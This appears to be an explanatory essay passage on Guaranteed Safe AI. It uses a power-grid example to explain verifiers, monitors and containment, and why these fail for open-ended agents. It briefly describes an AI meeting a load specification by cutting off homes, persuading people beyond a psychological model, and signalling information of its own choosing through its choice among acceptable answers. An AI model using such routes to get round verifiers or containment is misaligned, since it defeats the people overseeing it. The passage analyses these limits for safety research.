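For a power grid, Dickson's objections are mostly about things engineers would have to measure. The physics is well understood, and the fuses make up for missing data about individual homes. Inspectors can check the fuses and the cable's rating. The specification is short, but an obvious version that only requires the load to stay below 50 MW is wrong, because the AI could satisfy it by cutting off the homes. Also requiring that every home keep its supply would prevent this.

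A cautious model wastes capacity. If the homes usually draw 20 MW, a limit based on 30 MW leaves 10 MW unused most of the time. If the fuses allowed each home 5 kilowatts, the verifier would reject all charging because the homes could in theory use the whole cable, however unlikely that was. A less cautious model could use averages. If each home independently draws 1 or 3 kilowatts with equal probability, the total averages 20 MW with a standard deviation of only 0.1 MW, so almost 30 MW would be available for charging. But after a power cut, everyone's heating may start at once. The guarantee then fails when people need it, because the homes are no longer independent.

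Engineers can reduce this risk with a monitor that measures the load and stops the charging when it rises above what the model predicts. The monitor is useful even with a proof, because the proof shows that the cable is safe if the model is right, and the monitor can detect signs that the model is wrong. A commenter on Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, missed this condition when they called monitoring an excellent idea but objected that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Monitoring works here because the load is easy to measure and the charging can stop quickly without harming anyone.

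An open-ended agent that can write messages, create software and spend money has none of these advantages. Suppose its specification is that it never causes serious harm. If the world model includes every way people might respond to a message, almost every message could lead to serious harm, so the verifier has to reject almost all of them. If the model includes only likely responses, the proof depends on a theory of human psychology that nobody has. The agent may also be able to persuade people to do something the theory excludes, since no physical device limits their responses the way a fuse limits current. Another commenter, under the same reply, asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

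Ammann largely accepts this limit. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also excludes any AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which is the case that worried Goertzel. For the systems in between, she proposes containment, in which people would never deal with a powerful AI directly and would receive only answers that a verifier had approved.

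Containment is strongest when a task has only one correct answer. If a proof shows that the answer is correct and unique, the AI can only give it or withhold it, so it can send people at most one bit of information of its own choosing. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, its choice among them can carry 10 bits, and a long report or a computer program can carry far more. People most want an open-ended agent for tasks such as negotiating a contract or planning a company's next product, which usually have an enormous number of acceptable answers and no exact test for which ones are safe.
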